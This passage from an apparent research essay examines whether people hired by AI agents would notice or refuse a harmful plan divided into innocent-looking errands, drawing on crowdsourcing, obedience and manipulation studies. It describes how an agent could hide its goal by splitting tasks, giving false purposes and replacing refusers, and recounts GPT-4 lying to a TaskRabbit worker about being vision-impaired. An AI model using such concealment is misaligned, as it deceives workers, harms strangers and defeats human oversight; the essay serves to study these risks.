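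Lasecki and colleagues were worried about workers spying on requesters, and they also tested whether workers would help with such an attack. They say that reconstructing information from many small pieces almost always takes a coordinated group, because no one person sees enough of the tasks. But an agent that collects the answers can do the reconstruction itself. If three workers each supply one fact about a stranger, only the agent learns who the stranger is, unless the workers find one another and combine what they know.

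*CrowdMask* (Kaur, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) measured how much people can recognise from part of an image. All the workers who saw half of a credit card knew what it was, and 70% could still tell from a tenth of it. Identifying a particular person was much harder. About 60% of workers who saw a whole face could pick out the same person from six photographs, but only 13% could after seeing a third of the face, which is no better than guessing. The 13% figure comes from only about 15 people, and recognising an image is different from working out a plan, but the pattern may well be similar. Someone sent to check the side gate can easily tell what the job is, and that it probably relates to a visit to the house, but not who is visiting or why.

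Someone can also split a harmful aim into harmless-looking requests to language models, which then have the same difficulty as the workers.

### Invisible without any intent to hide

An agent's goal can be impossible to see even when the agent isn't hiding it, because efficient plans for different goals often look alike for much of their length. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, considered a robot hand reaching for one of two objects on a table. They assumed that someone watching uses Bayes' rule to judge each possible target by how well it explains the movement so far. When the objects are close together, a hand that goes straight to its target could be reaching for either one. To make its target clear, the hand has to curve away from the other object. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*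 (2025) describes the same choice between a straight path, which is efficient but ambiguous, and a clearer but less efficient curve.

Worst-case distinctiveness measures how long this ambiguity can last. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) defines it as the maximum number of steps an agent can take before it reveals its goal. In the delivery program, an honest plan and a burglary could both begin by finding a route and asking about the gate, and differ only at the third step. The worst-case distinctiveness is then two, and even an attentive worker can't tell the plans apart while carrying out the second step, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) describes the remedy of changing the setting so that an observer can infer the goal as early as possible.

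*WoRD* (2026), a paper on inferring where a moving agent is heading, assumes that the agent acts as if nobody were watching. Even then, the best plans for different goals may share a long opening. An observer who settles on one goal during that opening is making a mistake, even if the guess is right, because the evidence so far supports several goals. Likewise, the worker at the gate has no grounds for certainty about whether the job is a burglary or a delivery. The worker also sees less than the observers in this research, who normally watch every step from the beginning.

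A short brief with no explanation is weak evidence about the overall goal, because work toward good goals is often divided too. Tomašev and colleagues observe that an agent's usefulness increasingly depends on how well it can break up a complex objective and delegate the parts. Some requesters also divide work to protect people. Kaur and colleagues, for instance, cut up photographs so that workers could find and cover private details without seeing the whole picture.

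The agent's user may also be unaware of the goal. In a scenario from *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a user who doesn't want a crime tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme, with hired people registering the company and organising meetings. The people who registered the company did what they would have done for an honest business. The agent need not have misled them, since it could have hired people for each job as it came up.

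### What makes a goal easier to see

Some steps are harmful in themselves, and a worker can recognise those without knowing the rest of the plan. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one piece in 20 of a bad plan requires the worker to log in with a stranger's password, and that one piece in 10,000 of a good plan does. The likelihood ratio is 500, so a single such request raises the chance of a bad plan from 1% to 83%. The request is strong evidence even though most pieces of the bad plan don't include it, because good plans almost never do. This is why the account fraud listings on RentAHuman were recognisable. The smoke alarm plan has no such step, and a misaligned agent working for a respectable company may often not need one.

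An agent also has to reveal more when workers need context to do the job well. Showing each worker only a few letters of a page protects its contents, but Lasecki and colleagues warn that dividing tasks this way can worsen the results when the work depends on the whole. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly notes that when a person hands part of a job to an AI system, that part gets done more efficiently but fits the whole less well.

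Kaur and colleagues tested something close to this when they compared four sets of instructions for covering private details in photographs, using 1,821 workers. Workers given only a general question about sensitive information disagreed about what counted. Adding examples of sensitive information made them cover too much, more than half the image in five of six runs. Adding examples of what to leave visible didn't help much, because workers often ignored them. Workers did best when they were also told what the requester would need from the finished picture, such as being able to see which card was a library card.

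So an agent that doesn't tell its workers what a task is for may get worse work from them, especially on complex jobs, where workers have to adapt the plan as they go. But this gives people only limited protection against a hidden goal. A worker who knows that a requester wants to find a library card still doesn't know what the requester will do with it. An agent could also give a false purpose, and if that purpose calls for the same work as the real one, the work will be just as good.

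Evidence accumulates when someone works repeatedly for one agent. A worker who does 20 pieces of a plan knows as much as the 20 workers in the table, without having to find anybody. In the invented example, though, it would typically take about 55 pieces of a bad plan to raise the chance to 50%. Real workers may do better, since someone who stays for months also sees results, as the staff of the café in Stockholm did. They may do worse if they don't realise that several accounts belong to the same agent.

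Finally, workers can talk to each other. Of these conditions, only this one would help much with the smoke alarms, but talking doesn't always bring out the important facts. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone in a group knows point to the wrong answer, and each person also holds one fact the group needs to find the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave such tasks to 96 people in groups of four. In one, the group had to choose where to go in an emergency. Everybody knew that a bridge led to a city with hotels and supplies. One person also knew that the river was just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream was about to release water. The group had to combine these two facts to rule out the bridge.

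Before talking, 12.5% of people chose correctly among the three options, which is worse than guessing because the facts they all had were misleading. After a 15-minute group chat, 38.5% did. When people had all the facts from the start, 60.4% did, so talking closed only about half the gap. This fits older research. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on AI agents that reason in groups, cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups spend much more time on facts they all know than on facts that only one member knows. Workers directed by an agent would probably find it easiest to discuss what they have in common, such as the pay and the agent's manners, and might think a flat number too dull to mention.

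If a worker's colleagues are language models, they may not help much either. Li and colleagues found that groups of models averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion across 15 models, while single models with all the facts reached 80.7%. The models could use a fact once another had mentioned it, but they seldom asked what the others knew. Newer models may be better at this.

The people in these groups also had advantages that directed workers lack. They knew there was a problem to solve, all the necessary facts were somewhere in the group, and each person earned a dollar for the right answer. Even with every fact in front of them, about four in ten got it wrong.

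## Do people notice when their piece serves a harmful end?

Even when a piece contains a clue that the plan is bad, the worker may not notice it. The closest thing to a direct test dates from 2014 and involved no AI. Lasecki and colleagues hired people on Mechanical Turk to attack what looked like another requester's task, though both tasks belonged to the researchers.

### Five cents to attack a stranger's task

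The two tasks appeared under different requester names and paid five cents each. The first instructed workers to do the second, which was to type out the text in an image, and then come back and report. 1,140 people took part, with at least 140 in each version. In the baseline version, workers only had to click "done" when they came back, and 73.8% did so. Other versions added an instruction.

| What the first task told workers to do | What the image in the second task showed | Share who came back |
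|---|---|---|
| Click "done" afterwards | Handwriting | 73.8% |
| Copy the card's details and hand them over | A computer-drawn credit card in the name of "Card Holder" | 62.1% |
| Copy the card's details and hand them over | A photograph of a real-looking credit card | 32.8% |
| Type "sun" | A scrawled "fun" that could also be "sun" or "gun" | 75.0% |

The drop from 73.8% to 62.1% could be chance, but the drop to 32.8% is much too large for that.

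Both cards were fake, so copying either one did no harm. Workers got the same request each time, to take card details from one requester's task and give them to another requester. Only the picture changed, so they were reacting to how the task looked. A real account number in plain type might have seemed as harmless as the drawing, and most people would probably have copied it.

Nothing looked wrong in the task with the scrawled word. People who got no instruction most often read the word as "gun", but those told to type "sun" most often did so. The first requester had therefore changed the second requester's results, and workers were as willing to come back as in the baseline version.

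In another version, the image clearly said "length", but the instruction was still to type "sun". Significantly fewer people came back. Of those who did the task and saw the word, 28% typed "sun" and the rest typed "length", which protected the second requester. Some of those who typed "length" may have recognised sabotage, but others may have assumed that the instruction was a mistake or typed what they saw.

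The return rates have the same problem. The gap between the two cards, about 29 percentage points, doesn't reliably measure the share of workers who noticed something wrong with the photograph. Some may have noticed and copied the card anyway, and others may have dropped out without any thought of theft, perhaps because they feared losing their account or suspected that the task was a trap. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than the gap. Lasecki and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show why people dropped out. They examined one possible influence, pay, in a follow-up, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (2015).

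Each of these workers also saw both the card and the request to hand over its details, which made the harm easier to notice. An agent could split the card and the request between two people.

### Asking the agent

A worker who notices something odd can ask about it, as one did in a well-known test of OpenAI's GPT-4 around the time of its release in 2023. *The TaskRabbit example*, an account by the evaluators at ARC Evals (later METR), includes most of the transcript. They wanted to know whether the model could acquire resources and keep itself running, which included getting past the CAPTCHA puzzles on websites.

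People had already done much of the planning. In the prompt, they told GPT-4 to hire somebody to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They also gave it a login for the errand site TaskRabbit, a false name and a debit card. A researcher did the clicking and typing in the web browser, following GPT-4's instructions. GPT-4 offered $20 for the job, and the worker it chose opened the account.

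When GPT-4 tried to log in, it got another CAPTCHA. It planned to give the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would not have worked. The researcher replaced this step with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker, who solved the puzzle, but the site showed another. The worker then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the requester was a robot.

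GPT-4 came up with its answer without help. It reasoned that it should hide that it was an AI and make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Five minutes later, the worker sent the second solution. By then the puzzle had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

The worker noticed a good clue, since CAPTCHAs exist to tell people from robots. But only the agent was available to answer the question, and a plausible lie was enough to satisfy the worker. The worker asked who was making the request but never asked what the account was for. This was a single conversation with a model that is long out of date, and the evaluators helped the model at several points, so it doesn't show how often workers become suspicious or how often agents lie to them.

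### Secret work at Oak Ridge

People have also worked for years on goals their employers hid from them. During the Second World War, the US government built a secret city at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to produce uranium for the first atomic bombs. Tens of thousands of people worked there under compartmentalisation, meaning each person knew only what their own part required. At one plant the operators, many of them young women not long out of school, watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in range. This separated the kind of uranium needed for a bomb from the rest.

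Most Manhattan Project workers knew they were helping the war effort but didn't learn how until they heard the news about Hiroshima in August 1945. Those with scientific training had a better chance of guessing. Security rules discouraged everyone from discussing their work, so anyone who suspected the purpose could not easily check that suspicion against what others knew.

Secrecy also kept workers from noticing a danger that the project's leaders would have wanted them to notice. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled visiting Oak Ridge to warn that the plants were handling uranium in ways that could start an accidental chain reaction. The people storing the uranium could not have seen the risk because they didn't know what it was or how it behaved.

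People still disagree about whether building the bomb was a harmful goal, and many of the workers might have chosen to help if they had known about it. Oak Ridge is therefore better evidence that a large workforce can fail to discover the goal of its work than that it would fail to recognise a harmful goal.

### Labelling images for Project Maven

The crowd workers on Project Maven knew less than the staff at Oak Ridge, because they didn't know their work was military. Maven was a US Defense Department project to help analysts search drone video and choose targets. Google built the AI software for it. In October 2017, Google sent satellite images to the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight. Workers marked buildings, trees and other objects so the software could learn to tell them apart.

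An employee of the company told The Intercept (2019) that these workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, and that most of its customers stayed anonymous. A former worker said that people on the platform usually got a reason for a task, such as helping machines recognise a product, but did not learn which company would receive the data. Workers can get a true reason like this and still not know the overall goal, since software that recognises buildings is useful for both maps and air strikes.

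The labellers do not seem to have worked out what their work was for. Journalists found out from leaked emails. Google employees, who could learn about the contract inside the company, protested, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Even these employees had trouble learning its full scale, because executives told them it was worth $9 million when internal documents projected growth to $250 million.

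The Figure Eight employee, an account executive, knew of no ethical concerns among the labellers after the story came out. This is weak evidence that they didn't mind, because someone in that job may not hear what workers think, and labellers who had drawn boxes around buildings for an anonymous customer had no way of knowing whether the story was about their work.

### How some data workers became suspicious

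Krystal Kauffman, who did similar work on Mechanical Turk, did suspect that some tasks might serve a harmful end. *Done Data Work?* (Kauffman, 2026) describes labelling satellite and aerial images for a requester called GeoHIVE from late 2016. The early tasks involved finding whales, nesting cranes and tortoises, and Kauffman enjoyed them. Several years later, the tasks included finding border crossings in a desert, with footpaths and lone tyre tracks as examples. Kauffman completed a few and then stopped, fearing that somebody would use the data to catch people.

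Kauffman and other workers did not look into GeoHIVE until then. They found that it belonged to Maxar, a satellite company with contracts from the US Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. This made the suspicion more plausible, but Kauffman never learned what the border images were for.

It helped that Kauffman had worked for the same requester for years and so noticed when the targets changed. The requester had also kept the same name, which the workers could search for.

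Others have suspected a military purpose but learned even less. Miceli (2025), in *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’*, describes meeting Fatma, a young Syrian refugee who was labelling satellite images for a company in Bulgaria in 2019. Fatma thought the buildings and vehicles looked familiar, and hoped that the work wasn't for weapons. Her manager said that the company refused warfare projects and that the client made automatic piloting systems for air transport. The client's website gave the same description but added that its technology was also used in drones, including for surveillance, so neither the manager's answer nor the website settled whether the work had a military use.

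Talking to other workers did not tell Ismail what his work was for. He transcribed Somali recordings from a refugee camp in Kenya between 2015 and 2018 for Appen, a company that sells data for training AI. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reports that he and his friends often asked one another about the work's purpose. Each recording was a short fragment, such as two minutes of someone in a market, followed by someone else talking about security in the city. The friends could not find a connection between the fragments.

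The journalists found $17 million in US military contracts awarded to Appen, two of which mentioned Somali, but could not establish whether Ismail's recordings were part of either. A manager of Somali transcribers knew that some of his projects were for the military, but he also failed to get answers about one that made him uneasy. It is hard to blame workers for not noticing what their piece is for when a manager and a team of reporters could not find out.

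Workers have a much better chance of noticing a problem when it is in the material they are given. Miceli notes that Venezuelan data workers revealed in 2022 that robot vacuum cleaners were photographing people at home and that workers like themselves were looking at the pictures.

### Premise's gig workers

Premise, a San Francisco company, pays people through a phone app for small tasks such as taking photos and filling in surveys. In 2021 a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Gizmodo Australia summarised, found that Premise had received millions of dollars from the US military and had offered its workers abroad as a source of intelligence. The app didn't show workers who the client was, although Premise disclosed in its privacy policy that some clients might be governments.

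One worker in Kabul became suspicious of tasks on the Premise app because he knew the city. The app offered about 25 cents a task, and several tasks asked for photographs of Shiite mosques in an area that Islamic State had attacked repeatedly. He thought this might be spying and didn't do them. Premise said that photographing religious buildings was a standard task that it gave to people around the world. Both could be right, since the same instruction could look routine in one city and alarming in another, and only someone with local knowledge would see the difference.

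Local knowledge would not have helped workers recognise the purpose of another method in the company's documents. The documents described "proxy activities", such as counting bus stops or cash machines, which would get people to move around while their phones collected data in the background. A worker might wonder why the count was needed and still never guess that it was a pretext. A 2019 proposal for US special forces in Afghanistan also said that tasks should "safeguard true intent". Premise said the proposal described only what it could do, not the work it did for military clients.

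People can also suspect the wrong purpose. In Ukraine, people accused Premise's workers of being Russian agents who were using the app to help target military strikes. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the workers were taking photographs for a research project funded by the US Department of Defense. The accusers saw that the photographs might have a military use, but if the company's account is right, they were wrong about who the photographs were for. The workers were in danger, though they probably knew little more about the project than their accusers did.

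These cases can't show how often workers notice, because journalists are more likely to interview someone who grew suspicious than someone who counted bus stops for a week and thought no more about it.

### Noticing an AI's hidden aim

Recent experiments measure noticing more directly by giving an AI a hidden aim and recording how people respond, though the people get advice from the AI instead of carrying out pieces of its plan. For *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to make imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Some people talked to a neutral AI, some to an AI with the hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and some to an AI with the same aim and a set of psychological tactics. The researchers counted the people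 who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, but didn't ask them whether the AI had one.

| Decision | AI adviser | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive | Decisions that moved to a harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Neutral | 0% | 28.3% |
| Purchases | Hidden aim | 13.2% | 61.4% |
| Purchases | Hidden aim and tactics | 28.9% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 2.5% | 12.8% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 8.1% | 42.3% |
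| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 9.7% | 41.5% |

(The abstract gives slightly different figures for two of the harmful purchases, 35.8% with the neutral AI and 62.3% with the hidden aim.)

People who noticed something may not have mentioned it, so the true rates could be higher. The groups were also small, with around 40 people each. Still, the AI with a hidden aim shifted people's decisions much more often than it made them suspicious. For purchases, people noticed the AI with tactics about twice as often as the one without, and it was no more effective, so an agent may lose little by being subtle. For emotional decisions, the rates of suspicion were close enough to those for the neutral AI that the differences could be due to chance.

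In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies followed a script that called for some kind of manipulation, such as flattery or favouring one product. One reply suggested putting client names and internal messages in the presentation, which could have harmed people outside the conversation. Participants could click a flag on any suspicious reply, but 80% flagged none of the ten scripted replies.

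However, people can notice manipulation without flagging it. Some participants saw a warning whenever the software detected manipulation. Those who could dismiss the warning followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people who got no help, but they didn't flag significantly more replies. Some of them had probably become more cautious without clicking the flag.

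How often people notice also depends on how subtle researchers make the AI. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) first tested an adviser so pushy that people often recognised what it was doing. They made it subtler for the main experiment, in which 488 people asked for advice on topics such as managing money. People who saw no warnings rated their trust in the adviser's good intentions at 5.02 out of 7 on average. The average was 3.51 among those who saw labels on the manipulative replies and could open an explanation of the hidden aim. That is lower, but it hardly shows that they thought the adviser was acting in bad faith.

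Even the people who saw the labels questioned the AI's motives in only 4.6% of their messages, while they disputed the content of its advice in 28.4%. Workers who receive odd instructions may likewise argue about whether the instructions make sense without asking why anyone wants the job done.

Much of this research focuses more on whether people are swayed than on whether they notice. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a set of nine studies with 10,101 participants, measured how people's beliefs and behaviour changed after they talked to an AI with a covert goal.

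In most ways, it is harder for a directed worker to notice harm. The people in these experiments could read the whole conversation, and the bad advice was usually bad for them, so they could compare it with their own interests. A worker sees only one piece of the plan, and the harm may fall on a stranger. But an errand can include something that looks wrong in itself, like the photograph of the credit card, whereas advice about savings rarely does. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by having an agent divide a harmful plan among workers and then asking each worker what they think the work is for.

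It may also be hard for anybody to tell exactly what an AI is doing from its words alone. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the researchers first tried to identify the AI's tactics by reading the conversations. Two of them independently reviewed 100 replies, knowing that the AI was manipulative, and agreed only moderately. The labels used in the experiment came instead from the AI's own record of the tactics it had chosen.

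## Do people refuse once they notice, and does it matter that a machine is asking?

People can recognise that a task is harmful and still do it, most obviously for pay. In the 2015 follow-up to their credit card experiments, Lasecki and colleagues found that about a third of crowd workers would hand over potentially sensitive information from another requester's task, and that higher pay doubled that share. This suggests that about half of those who refused the lower pay would have accepted the higher pay, and that they refused more because of the money than out of concern for the stranger whose data was at stake.

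Lasecki and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because an attacker has to pay workers extra to behave badly. That added cost is less of an obstacle for an agent that has a company card and needs only a few workers than for a thief with a small budget.

### What people will run for a dollar

*It's All About The Benjamins* (Christin, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) is a study of how much an attacker would have to pay people to run an unknown program on their own computers. In September 2010, the researchers offered Mechanical Turk workers the chance to "get paid to do nothing". Workers had to download a program and leave it running for an hour, and nobody told them what it did. A consent form described a research project, but workers had no way to check this, since the project was fictitious and the program came from an unrelated website. The researchers raised the payment every week.

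| Pay | People who viewed the task | People who ran the program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 474 | 43% |

Pay made no difference between one cent and ten cents, but higher pay attracted people who were more aware of the danger. Workers who earned 50 cents or a dollar rated the danger of running such programs at 2.92 out of 5 on average, against 2.43 for those who earned less. Half of the downloads also requested full control of the computer, which makes newer versions of Windows show a warning, but this had no visible effect on how many people went ahead.

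The program was harmless, and any risk would have fallen mainly on the workers, although criminals do use infected computers to attack other people. Schneier (2014), in *Paying People to Infect their Computers*, points out that nobody knows who these workers were or whether they owned the computers. At least 17 of the 965 people who ran the program did so inside a virtual machine, which isolates the program from the rest of the computer, but they may have had reasons other than caution for using one.

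Workers discussed the task on their forums and decided it was legitimate because the requester paid on time and their antivirus software hadn't flagged the program. Neither fact shows that a program is safe. One worker wrongly believed the program was scanning for open network connections, and was happy to take the money anyway. So talking to other workers might expose a bad plan, but it can also reassure people for poor reasons.

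### When someone else presses the switch

A worker directed by an AI agent often contributes to the harm only indirectly, such as by finding an address or passing on a message. Stanley Milgram's well-known psychology experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s suggest that people are more willing to obey when their part is indirect. Milgram told participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake. In the first version, 65% of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When participants in a later version did a supporting task while somebody else gave the shocks, obedience rose to 92.5%, according to *Only giving orders?*, a study of how it feels to give and receive commands.

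These participants knew about the shocks and could see what their own task was helping with, but most of them continued.

In 1974 Kilham and Mann split Milgram's procedure between a person who passed on the order and a person who carried it out. Those who passed it on were more obedient. An AI agent could put people in either position, for example by asking one worker to hire and instruct another.

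Milgram's studies have serious problems as evidence. The psychologist Gina Perry, who listened to the recordings, argued that the experimenter often departed from his script to keep people going, and that many participants suspected the shocks were fake. If so, the 65% obedience rate overstates how many people would have hurt someone. The psychologists Haslam and Reicher argued that people continued because they believed in the scientific purpose, not because they gave in to orders. That explanation is about as worrying for workers directed by AI agents, since an agent can easily say that a task serves a worthy purpose.

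Ethical objections now rule out an exact repeat of Milgram's experiments, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) used a virtual environment. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) proposed having pairs of volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks.

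Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, used mild shocks of this kind to study people who relay orders. Each participant lay in a brain scanner, heard the experimenter say whether to give a shock, and pressed a button to pass the order to another person. Two of the 40 participants did the opposite of what the experimenter told them, and another kept sending shocks after being told not to. Twelve others sent so few shocks that the researchers left them out of the brain analysis.

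This behaviour isn't direct evidence of how people would act if the harm were serious, because the victims had agreed to the shocks and both people had felt them beforehand. The brain scans may be more useful. When the victim received a shock, regions associated with empathy responded less in people who had relayed the order than in people from an earlier study who had pressed the final button themselves. The response was just as weak in people who had freely chosen to order the shock. Someone who checks a side gate for an unknown purpose is further from the harm than any of these participants, and will probably feel even less empathy.

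### A voice on the telephone

In all these experiments, the person giving the orders was in the building. An agent's orders usually come from a distance, as they did in a hospital experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling in 1966. A caller gave nurses a made-up doctor's name and told them to give a patient 20 mg of a fictional drug called Astroten. The dose looked dangerous and hospital guidelines forbade nurses to act on a call like this, but 21 of the 22 nurses would have given the drug.

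Rank and Jacobson repeated Hofling's experiment in the 1970s with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Most refused. Hofling's nurses may therefore have obeyed more because the drug was unfamiliar and they had nobody to ask than because of weak character. People who run errands for an AI agent often have an unfamiliar task and nobody to ask, too.

### Orders from an AI supervisor

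Workers seem less willing to do something wrong for a supervisor they know is a machine. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 people in total. Two compared an AI supervisor with a human one, and in both, including one where participants had money at stake, people were less likely to follow unethical instructions from the AI. Part of the reason was perceived mind, which is how far people believe something can think and feel. The other two experiments examined this by varying how much of a mind an AI or human supervisor seemed to have. Age and a general tendency to comply without argument also affected the result.

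*Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (2024) reports the same pattern for good advice. People were less likely to follow a recommendation to behave ethically when it came from an AI supervisor than from a human one, because they worried less about what the AI would think of them. Together, the two papers suggest that people discount an AI's authority in general, not just when their conscience objects. This would protect outsiders when the agent's goal is bad but harm them when the agent is trying to stop a worker from cutting corners.

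A more recent experiment found that people were no less likely to follow a rule from an AI than one from a person. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Among participants who learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% when the rule came from another person.

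Suri and colleagues predicted that participants would obey a human's rule more than ChatGPT's, partly because people feel closer to other people than to a chatbot. Participants did report feeling less close to ChatGPT, but this made no difference to how many complied.

These results may be consistent with those of Lanz and colleagues, because following a pointless rule is costly but not wrong. Perhaps people follow instructions from a machine as readily as from a person unless the instructions raise a moral question. If so, distrust of AI will do little to stop people from carrying out a harmful plan whose steps all look harmless. Attitudes may also have changed between the two sets of experiments, since Suri and colleagues collected their data in December 2025, when far more people were used to chatbots.

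An agent can also give reasons, which seem to make it more persuasive. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people in Russia answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group first heard actors on a video call give answers that most people would reject. Two other groups heard such answers from what they believed was an AI, one with a sentence or two of philosophical justification and one without. The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did, and clearly more than the AI that gave none.

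This was a small study, and its measure of conformity is confusing. The paper describes it as the distance from the answers of a control group that heard nobody else's opinion, but treats a short distance as a sign of more conformity, when one would expect it to mean less. The participants also gave opinions rather than carrying out orders. Still, a language model can easily write a justification, and a directing agent could put one in every brief.

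Another question is whether a machine needs a body to have authority over people. In a 2018 experiment by Kramer and others, cited by Venerina and colleagues, robots could sway people's judgements about what they saw almost as much as other people could. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, studied how a robot's physical presence and likeness to a human affect compliance. Most AI agents that direct people have no body, but they can sound very human in a chat or on the phone. In the experiments on ethical advice, people complied more when the AI supervisor seemed more human.

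### Instructions to cheat

If people sometimes refuse to do wrong, replacing them with software could remove a safeguard. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this by giving people and language models the same instructions. The instructions came from other people, so the experiments show how readily workers refuse to cheat, but not whether they would respond differently if a machine asked.

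In one game, a person called the principal earned more for higher reported die rolls and wrote instructions for someone else to do the reporting. Some principals asked for a six whatever the die showed. In another game, principals had to declare their earnings and pay 35% of them to the Red Cross as a tax, and some asked the other party to declare nothing. The people who received these instructions earned a small bonus for doing what the principal wanted.

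When told to cheat completely, people fully complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time, depending on the game. Language models did so about 60% of the time in the tax game and 95% in the die game. Explicitly forbidding the model to misreport the die at the end of the principal's instructions reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty. The four models in the study are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

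The results of the tax game are less flattering to people than the headline suggests.

| Response to a request to declare nothing | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Declared everything | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part | 39% | 4% |
| Declared nothing | 26% | 61% |

People and models were equally likely to be fully honest. The difference is that many people cheated the Red Cross out of only some of the money. Partial compliance also happens in ordinary jobs. Spector's *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions* describes research on employees whose supervisors had asked them to do things like falsify documents or charge customers for something they hadn't received. Roughly a third said they had complied, a third had refused, and a third had complied in part, sometimes after negotiating. These are self-reports, so the true share who complied may well be higher.

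Partial compliance may be enough for an agent that directs people. A worker who reports when a house is empty but refuses to photograph the locks has still given a burglar useful information.

Köbis and colleagues also found that people instructing a machine were less honest when their instructions could be vaguer. When participants reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine an exact rule for each roll, about 75% asked for honesty. But when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial let them benefit from cheating without asking for it. Someone who runs a directing agent usually gives it a broad goal too, and can let the agent decide what to ask of people. The operator may then feel no more responsible than the worker does. In *Only giving orders?*, people who gave orders for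 others to carry out also felt less in control of the results, whether or not the results were harmful.

### How much would refusals slow a plan down?

The people in these games were explicitly asked to cheat and knew exactly what the cheating would do. A worker directed by an AI agent has to notice the harm before refusing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of workers notice that their piece of the task serves a bad goal, and 60% of those refuse. Then 18% of all workers refuse and 82% do the work, which is within the range of compliance that Köbis and colleagues found for language models. A person who sees only one piece of a task may therefore be no better a safeguard than a model that sees the whole request.

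Suppose that a plan has ten such pieces and that workers decide independently. The chance that at least one person refuses is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. An agent that passes each refused piece to the next available worker can still finish the plan, using about 12 people on average instead of ten (10 ÷ 0.82). The refusals make the plan slightly slower and more expensive. They stop it only if the agent runs out of people, or if someone who refused tells a person with the power to intervene.

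An agent could reduce refusals further by choosing its workers. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, principals could look at how people and machines had reported past die rolls before picking one to report for them, and they preferred the dishonest ones. A marketplace that shows who has completed which jobs gives an agent similar information. Even without bad intent, an agent that rehired people who finished quickly and asked few questions would gradually collect the workers least likely to object.

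Refusal works much better when the agent can't replace the person. If a plan needs one particular pharmacist's signature, that pharmacist can stop it by refusing. People in such jobs also tend to have training and a professional duty to someone other than the requester, as the court staff who ignored risk scores did. So people probably are a check that automation would remove, but mostly in jobs where they know what they are contributing to and are hard to replace. People who take errands on an open marketplace usually don't know what they are contributing to and are easy to replace.

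### Would distrust of AI bosses last?

The experiments with AI supervisors were short, and the supervisor had much less power over participants than an employer has over someone who needs the job. In *Feeling Obliged to Follow*, an online experiment with 615 full-time employees, some participants thought about their working lives and others about their private lives before receiving a rule that would help an organisation but might be unethical. Among people who readily accept hierarchy, those thinking about work followed the rule more. If a reminder of being an employee has this effect, depending on a real employer for income probably has a larger one.

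Depending on an agent for work could also remove one reason people ignore AI. In the research on ethical advice, people ignored the AI partly because they didn't fear its judgement. Workers have reason to fear the judgement of an agent that rates them and decides who gets the next job. The clerk who ignored some of Luna's requests had guaranteed pay, which people on an open marketplace don't have.

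Workers who take a machine for a person, as the TaskRabbit worker apparently did with GPT-4, will not distrust it for being a machine. Even workers who know that their manager is a machine may forget it over time. Lanz and colleagues traced part of the resistance to the belief that an AI has less of a mind than a person. An AI manager that remembers a worker's children and apologises for a late payment will weaken that belief, whether or not it has a mind.

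Working daily with an agent as unreliable as Mona may instead teach people to question it more than any experiment does. But they learn to doubt its competence, which is little help when an agent has become very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

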